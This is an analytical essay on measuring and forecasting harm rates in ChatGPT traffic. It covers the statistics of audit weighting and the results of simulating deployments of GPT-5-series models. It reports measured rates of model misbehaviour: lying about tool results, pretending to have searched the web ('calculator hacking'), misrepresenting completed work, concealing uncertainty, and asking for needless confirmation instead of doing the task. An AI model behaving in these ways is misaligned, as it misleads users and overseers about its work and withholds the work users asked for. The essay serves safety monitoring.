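A language model assigned all the topics. For the 2025 paper, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini read each sampled message and up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, then chose one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. Earlier messages provide context for requests such as "10 more", which are unclear on their own. In the paper's example, that message follows a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

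Signals uses the same written instructions as the 2025 paper, but their figures for July 2024 differ by about two percentage points for writing and three for practical guidance. Their sampling methods differ. The 2025 paper picked conversations at random and then one message from each, so messages in long conversations were less likely to be selected than messages in short ones. It excluded people who gave an age under 18, whereas Signals includes only accounts with a declared adult age, which seems to leave out people who gave no age. Signals' monthly figures are also 28-day averages. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

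The current version of Signals also differs slightly from earlier versions. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), Rijo explains that version 3.0 increased the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the figures for earlier months.

Joining the two series could therefore create false trends. The 2025 paper reported that information-seeking made up 24% of messages in July 2025, so the later figure of one in five looks like a fall. The share of messages unrelated to work would also appear to fall, from 73% in June 2025 to 67.8% in September 2026. Within Signals, however, that share rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Only monthly figures from a single series can show whether either share has really fallen since mid-2025.

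Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison, as it was for Clio's shares, which also came from a sample of a million. OpenAI adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, but the formula it published with the first version of Signals implies a typical error of at most about two dozen messages per count.

OpenAI already post-stratifies by day when it calculates these shares. Its logging system has not always sampled the same proportion of messages, so it weights each message to make every day's share of the monthly sample match that day's known share of traffic.

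### The error from an outdated share

Let Vₕ be the old share of category h, Wₕ its current share and pₕ its current harm rate. An estimate weighted by the old shares averages Σ Vₕpₕ over repeated samples, but the true rate is Σ Wₕpₕ. The bias is therefore

Σ (Vₕ − Wₕ) pₕ.

The number of audits does not appear in this formula, so auditing more outputs will not reduce the bias. Because both sets of shares add up to 100%, the differences between them add up to zero, and the bias disappears if every category has the same harm rate. Outdated shares bias the estimate most when harm rates differ most between categories, which is also when correct shares are most useful.

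In the constructed week, the sensitive topic had 5% of traffic and a harm rate of 2%, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Suppose the topic's share grows to 8% while both harm rates stay the same. The true overall rate is now 8% × 2% + 92% × 0.1% = 0.252%, but the estimate based on the old shares is still 0.195%, which is 0.057 percentage points too low.

The plain sample rate from an audit of 20,000 outputs has a standard error of 0.035 points, and the bias from using the old category shares is 1.6 times as large. Using the correct shares would have reduced the variance by about 1%. Using the old shares more than triples the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, and the usual 95% interval then contains the true rate about half the time.

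The next table uses the formula to calculate the error from weighting a September 2026 audit by the July 2024 shares in Signals. It uses real changes in ChatGPT's shares and hypothetical harm rates.

| Topic | Old share minus current share | Harm rate (constructed) | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +12.7 points | 0.1% | +0.013 points |
| Practical guidance | −2.0 points | 0.2% | −0.004 points |
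| Technical help | +8.9 points | 0.1% | +0.009 points |
| Multimedia | −6.8 points | 1% | −0.068 points |
| Everything else | −12.8 points | 0.2% | −0.026 points |
| Total | 0 | | −0.076 points |

The true rate would be 0.244%, but the old shares would give an estimate of 0.168%, almost a third too low. Multimedia causes most of the error because of its high harm rate, even though writing's share changed by nearly twice as much.

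Even last month's category shares can be too old to improve the estimate. The plain sample rate is the same weighted sum with the audit sample's own shares as the weights, so old shares help only if they are closer to the current shares than the sample's usually are. In an audit of 20,000 outputs, the sample share of a topic with 8.8% of traffic has a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. Multimedia's share rose by an average of 0.26 points a month between July 2024 and September 2026, so last month's exact share would, on average, have been a slightly worse guide to the current share than the audit sample's.

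Comparing the sample's topic shares with the known ones will reveal a large discrepancy but not its cause. In the constructed case, about 8% of the audit sample is on the sensitive topic, compared with 5% in the old count, a gap of about 19 standard errors. The faulty script described earlier caused the same kind of discrepancy by drawing too many sensitive outputs. Reweighting removed that error because the known shares were right, but here it creates an error because the sample is right and the known shares are out of date. To find out which is wrong, the developer has to check how the script drew the sample and when and how the system counted the shares.

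### When the tagger changes

A category's share can also change because its definition has changed. The 2025 paper used 24 categories, while an analysis of new ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI published in June 2026 used 53. Even when the list of categories stays the same, similar messages can fall into different categories. In the 2025 paper, a question about the Boston Marathon's qualifying times counts as seeking information, but a request for a training plan suited to the user's fitness counts as practical guidance. These two categories make up about half of all messages, so a small change in the classification instructions could move a lot of traffic from one to the other.

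Tagging mistakes alone, as noted earlier, cause no bias if one tagger labels both population and sample. Suppose that a tagger catches 80% of the sensitive outputs in the original constructed week and wrongly tags 1% of the others, and that its mistakes are unrelated to harm. It tags 4.95% of traffic as sensitive. The harm rate is 1.64% among tagged outputs and 0.12% among the rest, and weighting these by the tagger's own shares gives

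4.95% × 1.64% + 95.05% × 0.12% = 0.195%,

which is the true rate. The mistakes only reduce the variance saving, from 0.9% to 0.6%.

Suppose the developer updates the tagger before counting the population but keeps the old tags on the audit sample. The new version catches 95% of sensitive outputs and wrongly tags 4% of the others, so it tags 8.55% of all outputs as sensitive. Applying that share to the harm rates found with the old tags gives an estimate of 0.250%, which is 28% too high even though neither the traffic nor the model has changed. The bias formula still applies, with the new tagger's share in place of Vₕ and the old tagger's share in place of Wₕ.

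Replacing the underlying language model or changing how much of the conversation it is given could have the same effect. If the system tags all traffic using ten earlier messages as context but tags the audited messages on their own, it may put a request like "10 more" in different categories in the two counts.

Using another company's shares is even riskier. The 2025 paper found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming and contrasted this with Anthropic's finding that 33% of work-related Claude conversations were. The two services have different users, and the figures also have different denominators, because Anthropic counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

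### Traffic outside the frame

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied how OpenAI's models misbehave in use, based on about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They also left out users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with file attachments, which their system could not process. They say their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

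These exclusions mostly reflect privacy choices, contracts and technical limits, but they could still affect a harm rate. People may choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they don't want on record. The 2025 usage paper also excluded banned accounts. Doing the same in a harm audit could remove some of the worst conversations, and the measured rate would fall whenever the company banned more people.

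Knowing the topic shares for all traffic, including the excluded part, would correct only some of the error. Suppose Temporary Chats make up 10% of a service's traffic and the other 90% matches the original constructed week. In Temporary Chats, 20% of outputs are on the sensitive topic, and 4% of those are harmful instead of 2%.

| Estimate | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Audit of the other 90% only | 0.195% |
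| The same audit, weighted by topic shares for all traffic | 0.224% |
| True rate for all traffic | 0.264% |

Weighting corrects for the greater number of sensitive outputs in Temporary Chats but not for their higher harm rate. If the developer audited no Temporary Chats and assumed nothing about them, it could say only that the overall rate is between 0.18% (if no Temporary Chat outputs are harmful) and 10.2% (if all of them are). It would do better to report a rate for the traffic it can sample, along with that traffic's share of the total.

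The shares also have to cover the same kinds of conversations as the audit. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and, like the study by Williams and colleagues, excludes Enterprise and Codex. But Signals' multimedia topic includes requests to analyze an image, and if those images were uploaded files, many such requests would be missing from the study. Weighting the study's results by the Signals shares would then give full weight to multimedia results from an incomplete sample.

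A sampling frame can also change even if people keep using the model in the same way. Williams and colleagues note that privacy updates could alter which conversations are available. If many users with sensitive conversations opted out in the same month, the measured harm rate would fall even if the model behaved as before.

### Using 2023 conversations to test 2026 models

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's logs. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to test how well older public data could substitute for those logs. WildChat contains conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymized transcripts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) date the conversations to between April 2023 and May 2024.

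Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response. An AI grader labelled the responses for various kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those in real traffic after each model's release. They repeated this with recent ChatGPT conversations.

They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimated and true rates by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent conversations. If the true rate were 0.1%, an error of 2.44 would mean an estimate of either 0.244% or 0.041%. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

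The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 does not isolate the effect of age, because WildChat's users knew that their conversations would become public, which may have discouraged sensitive ones. Recent conversations also do not guarantee an accurate estimate. They still gave an error of 1.75, partly because the test setup did not fully reproduce real use.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and found that the estimates were worst where use had changed most. For six kinds of misbehavior closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about using tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

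An outside researcher could try to correct WildChat's mix of topics by weighting its results by the current topic shares that Signals publishes. The 2025 usage paper came with topic labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, and Signals uses the same labeling instructions. The weighting would be ordinary post-stratification if the same model had assigned both sets of labels. It would help if the main problem were, for example, too many writing requests, but it would not help much with agentic work. A short programming question from 2023 and a long task with many tool calls in 2026 can both count as technical help, and giving the short questions more weight does not make them resemble the long tasks.

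### Matching the shares to the sample

The developer can avoid most of these errors by waiting until the period ends before estimating anything. For a weekly rate, it waits until the week's logs are complete, then counts the category shares and draws the audit sample from the same copy of the logs. If it counts the shares on Monday and draws the sample on Friday, users may delete conversations in between, so the shares and the sample may cover slightly different traffic.

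The shares should cover the same period as the sample. Over a long period, the developer also has to allow for growth in traffic. Consumer ChatGPT messages rose from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million a day in June 2025. Auditing the same number of messages each day that year would have given a message from the first day almost six times the weight of one from the last. Weighting each day by its share of the year's traffic, as OpenAI does within each month for Signals, removes this imbalance.

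If tagging all the traffic costs too much, a new random sample is usually better than an old complete count. Tagging 200,000 current outputs would estimate an 8% share with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. In the constructed case, that would add about 0.001 percentage points of error to the estimated harm rate, compared with 0.057 from the outdated share.

Freezing the tagger means using the same model, instructions, category list and amount of context for both counts. If the developer has already tagged the population with a new version, it can run that version on the audit sample too. This requires new topic tags for only 20,000 outputs, and the human harm labels stay the same. To compare harm rates over time within each topic, the developer must retag earlier audit samples, much as OpenAI restated earlier months when it released Signals 3.0.

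A forecast cannot use category shares from the period it covers, because that traffic does not exist yet. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but later analysis suggested that using only the most recent ones might have reduced their errors. For a period that has ended, a developer that cannot get matching shares can report the plain sample rate. In the constructed case, the variance of that rate is only about 1% higher than that of an estimate using perfect shares.

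## Harm rates before and after the GPT-5 series releases

A new model can change the harm rate within a topic even if people keep sending the same messages, and updating the topic shares does not correct for that. Williams and colleagues, who simulated deployments of OpenAI's models, found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 one kind of misbehavior became three times as common, another fell by more than half, and several barely changed. A developer that applies harm rates from an old audit to a new model may therefore get a badly wrong estimate, but it can use the same audit in other ways without biasing the estimate.

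### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues picked user messages at random from real conversations with the previous model. They deleted everything after each message and had the new model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share it flagged for each kind became the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

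These 20 categories are kinds of misbehavior, whereas the categories in earlier sections were kinds of traffic. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine cover the model's own conduct, such as inventing web search results. One of these, reasoning about being in a test, is not harmful in itself.

The roughly 1.3 million conversations took place between August 2025 and March 2026, with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. More than half come from two weeks in March, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release and improved their simulation afterwards. They registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

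### Rates that moved and rates that did not

The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for about half of the behaviors.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
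| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or making up a result. Confirmation hacking means asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

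Sampling error cannot explain the largest changes. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled after GPT-5.2. At GPT-5.2's rate, even 200,000 responses would contain 130 cases, which gives a relative standard error of about 9%. Changes in the rarest behaviors are less certain. The rate for extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, but at the lower rate even a million responses would contain only eight cases.

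The rates did not follow a steady trend either. The rate for hate was 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4.

Replacing the model, rather than new conversations, caused most of the rise in lying about tools. The forecast of 198.2 reproduced nearly all of the increase using GPT-5.4's responses to messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2. A developer using GPT-5.2's harm rates would have missed most of the increase, even with fully current topic shares.

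### Forecasts compared with the last release's rates

The simplest forecast assumes that each rate will not change. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would be more accurate, but the results did not support it. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviors. Its average score, which penalizes a forecast for giving the observed number of cases a low probability, was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

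That score depends heavily on a few behaviors. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly offset its excellent one for lying about tools, and its error on calculator hacking was nearly as large as its overall deficit. A copying mistake in the registered data also gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look much worse than it was. With the uncorrected figure, the simulation had the better average score, but not significantly (p = 0.20).

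The simulation and GPT-5.2's rates also look similarly accurate as forecasts on the ratio measure used for WildChat. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The simulation was off by more than a factor of two for five behaviors, and GPT-5.2's rates were off by that much for seven. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and observed rates across three releases, but this is mostly because some behaviors are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

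Carrying the old rates forward was often adequate, but a developer cannot tell in advance which rates will hold. The simulation was more accurate than the old rate for only three of the nine rates that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but for eight of the 11 that changed more.

The simulation can also predict the direction of a change, whereas carrying a rate forward always predicts no change. Across three releases, 13 rates for disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously drawn bad responses, was correct for seven.

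### Changed conversations and imperfect simulation

A forecast can fail because people send different messages to the new model or because the simulation does not reproduce real use. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and messages are the same as in real use, so any difference in the harm rate must, apart from chance, come from the simulation. Any difference between the harm rates from replaying GPT-5.4's conversations and GPT-5.2's must come from the conversations.

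Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The change in conversations mattered less, but the older conversations came less than four months before the newer ones, a much smaller gap than WildChat's.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Changes in the conversations can explain a factor of at most about 2.5 in this gap, so imperfect simulation must explain a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the simulation's error came from generating responses with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

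GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast of calculator hacking, though still only about a third of the actual rate. But there was no earlier rate to use as a forecast when the behavior first appeared, in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that an automated search of simulated responses would have revealed the behavior before GPT-5.1 was released.

A simulation cannot forecast very rare harm. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

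OpenAI has since changed how it uses the method. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed the same kind of traffic with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It called these the only significant changes, but its test would flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance.

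The simulation had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

### Three ways to use an old audit

Replaying conversations requires new labels for the new responses. A developer may also want to use the labels from its last audit, and the effect of a release depends on how it uses them. Suppose that, in the constructed week, a release cuts the sensitive topic's harm rate from 2% to 0.5%. The topic still has 5% of traffic, and the rate elsewhere is still 0.1%, so the overall rate falls from 0.195% to

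5% × 0.5% + 95% × 0.1% = 0.12%.

One option is to skip the new audit and multiply the old harm rates by the current shares. This still gives 0.195%, which is 63% too high. Writing p′ₕ for the old harm rate in category h and pₕ for the new one, the bias is

Σ Wₕ(p′ₕ − pₕ).

The bias remains even though the shares Wₕ are correct, and as with outdated shares, a larger audit would not reduce it. After this release, a new random audit of about 1,800 outputs would have the same mean squared error as the old audit of 20,000, even though the new audit would find only two harmful outputs on average.

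Another option is to draw a new random audit and take only the slope from the old one. In the regression estimator, ȳ + b(μx − x̄), the old slope b is 2% − 0.1%, or 1.9 percentage points. Suppose the new audit of 20,000 contains 1,050 outputs on the topic instead of 1,000, and 24 harmful outputs in all. The estimate is

0.120% + 1.9% × (5% − 5.25%) = 0.115%.

The new slope would be 0.5% − 0.1%, or 0.4 percentage points, so the old slope makes the correction almost five times too large. But another random sample is about as likely to contain too few outputs on the topic, which would make the old slope overcorrect in the other direction. Over repeated samples, x̄ averages μx, so the correction averages zero for any slope fixed before the audit.

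One can get the same estimate by treating the old harm rates as predictions. Each output on the sensitive topic has a predicted harm rate of 2%, and every other output has one of 0.1%. The predictions average 0.195% over all traffic and 0.200% over the audit sample, and the difference estimator adds the gap between the sample's actual and predicted rates:

0.195% + (0.120% − 0.200%) = 0.115%.

The first option ends with an estimate of 0.195%, which can be corrected with the new audit. Mozer notes that bad predictions reduce precision, but here the old slope raises the variance by only 0.8% compared with the plain sample rate, because topic explains so little of the variation in harm. In general, an old slope lowers the variance if it has the same sign as the current best slope and is less than twice as large.

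The developer could also use forecasts from a simulation as the predictions. If the forecasts were wrong by the same amount in every topic, the error would cancel, because it would shift the average prediction equally in the traffic and in the sample.

The remaining option is to fit the slope again on the new audit. This is post-stratification, which is approximately unbiased in a large audit.

| Method | Average estimate (true rate 0.12%) | Variance compared with a plain new audit of 20,000 |
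|---|---|---|
| Old harm rates, current shares, no new audit | 0.195% | Not comparable |
| Old slope, new random audit | 0.12% | +0.8% |
| Slope fitted on the new audit | About 0.12% | −0.04% |

With topic shares, no choice of slope improves much on the plain sample rate. The choice matters more with a good AI judge, such as the earlier hypothetical one that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If a release halves the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05% without changing the judge's error rates, the best slope falls from 0.47 to 0.31. Using the old slope with a new random audit would still reduce the variance by 20%, compared with 28% for the best slope. If the new audit contains too few harmful outputs to estimate a slope well, keeping the old one may be safer.

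### Pooling several weeks

A developer that audits every week can also average several weeks' results. If the harm rate is constant, this reduces the variance far more than using topic shares does. At a harm rate of 0.195%, averaging four weekly audits of 20,000 outputs each reduces the standard error from 0.031 to 0.016 percentage points and the variance by 75%.

If the developer wants the average rate over the four weeks, pooling introduces no bias as long as it weights each week by its traffic. But if the developer wants this week's rate, the older weeks add bias whenever the rate has changed. After the constructed release, a four-week average would give 0.176% in the first week, then 0.158%, 0.139% and 0.120%, so a sudden improvement would look gradual. In the first week, the pooled estimate would have a smaller standard error than that week's audit alone, but more than five times the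 mean squared error.

The best compromise depends on how much the rate has changed. Let V be the variance of one week's estimate, and let δ be the change in the true rate since last week. If last week's result gets weight λ and this week's gets 1 − λ, the mean squared error is

λ²δ² + (λ² + (1 − λ)²)V.

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. The best weight for last week is

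λ = V / (2V + δ²).

If the rate hasn't changed, this gives each week half the weight. If it has changed by one standard error, last week should get a third. A simple average of the two weeks is more accurate than this week's audit alone when δ² is less than 2V. In the constructed week, the change would have to be less than 0.044 percentage points, or 23% of the rate. With ten times as many audits, the limit would fall to 0.014 points, so a developer that audits more should pool less.

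A developer cannot reliably tell from the audits alone whether the change is small enough. The difference between two weekly estimates has a variance of 2V, so a change at the limit is only one standard error of that difference. Even the constructed release, which lowers the overall rate by 38%, would produce no significant difference between two weekly audits of 20,000 about half the time. A developer that keeps pooling until a test detects a change will therefore often pool across a release that altered the rate substantially. It should decide when to stop pooling from what it knows about the system, much as Deming advised for predictions.

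### When to restart

A new model release is the clearest reason to restart the estimate, because the largest changes in the study tended to occur between models. For the typical behavior, however, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one deployment to the next. Sampling error probably explains some of this weekly variation for rare behaviors. OpenAI also updated system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) during the deployments, so a model's harm rate may change even when its name does not.

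The name can also hide a change to the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to respond better to people in distress. The model was still called GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that the update cut responses falling short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. A developer that gave equal weight to audits from before and after such an update would estimate a rate almost twice the new one. (The update concerned the default model, not the Thinking models that Williams and colleagues studied.)

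The developer should therefore keep a dated record of changes to the model, its system prompt, its tools and its safety filters, and restart the average after any change that could plausibly affect the harm being measured. A new browser tool would require a restart, at least for lying about tools, but a fix to how the app displays dates would not. Restarting too often only makes the estimate less precise. If the first week's audit after a release is too imprecise, the developer can audit more outputs that week. Auditing 80,000 would provide as much information as four ordinary weeks.

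A gradual release does not require discarding all the old audits if the logs record which version wrote each response. The developer can then treat versions as categories with known shares. Suppose that the new version handles 30% of traffic in its first week and the old version handles the rest, so that the week's true rate is

70% × 0.195% + 30% × 0.12% = 0.1725%.

The developer can estimate the old version's rate from four weeks of audits and the new version's from this week's alone. With 20,000 audits a week, this lowers the standard error from 0.029 to 0.018 percentage points. This method relies on the old version's rate staying the same over the four weeks. That rate could change if, for example, paying customers get the new version first and the remaining users bring different problems.

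Harm rates from different weeks can be compared only if every week is labeled in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its own, because policies, graders and datasets change. The forecast rate of harassment for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000 responses, 86% below the rate observed for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had changed its simulation in between, so the model may account for little of the difference. A developer that changes its definition of harm or its grader can keep the older weeks only if it relabels their transcripts. If it has deleted those transcripts, it has to start over, even though the model is the same.
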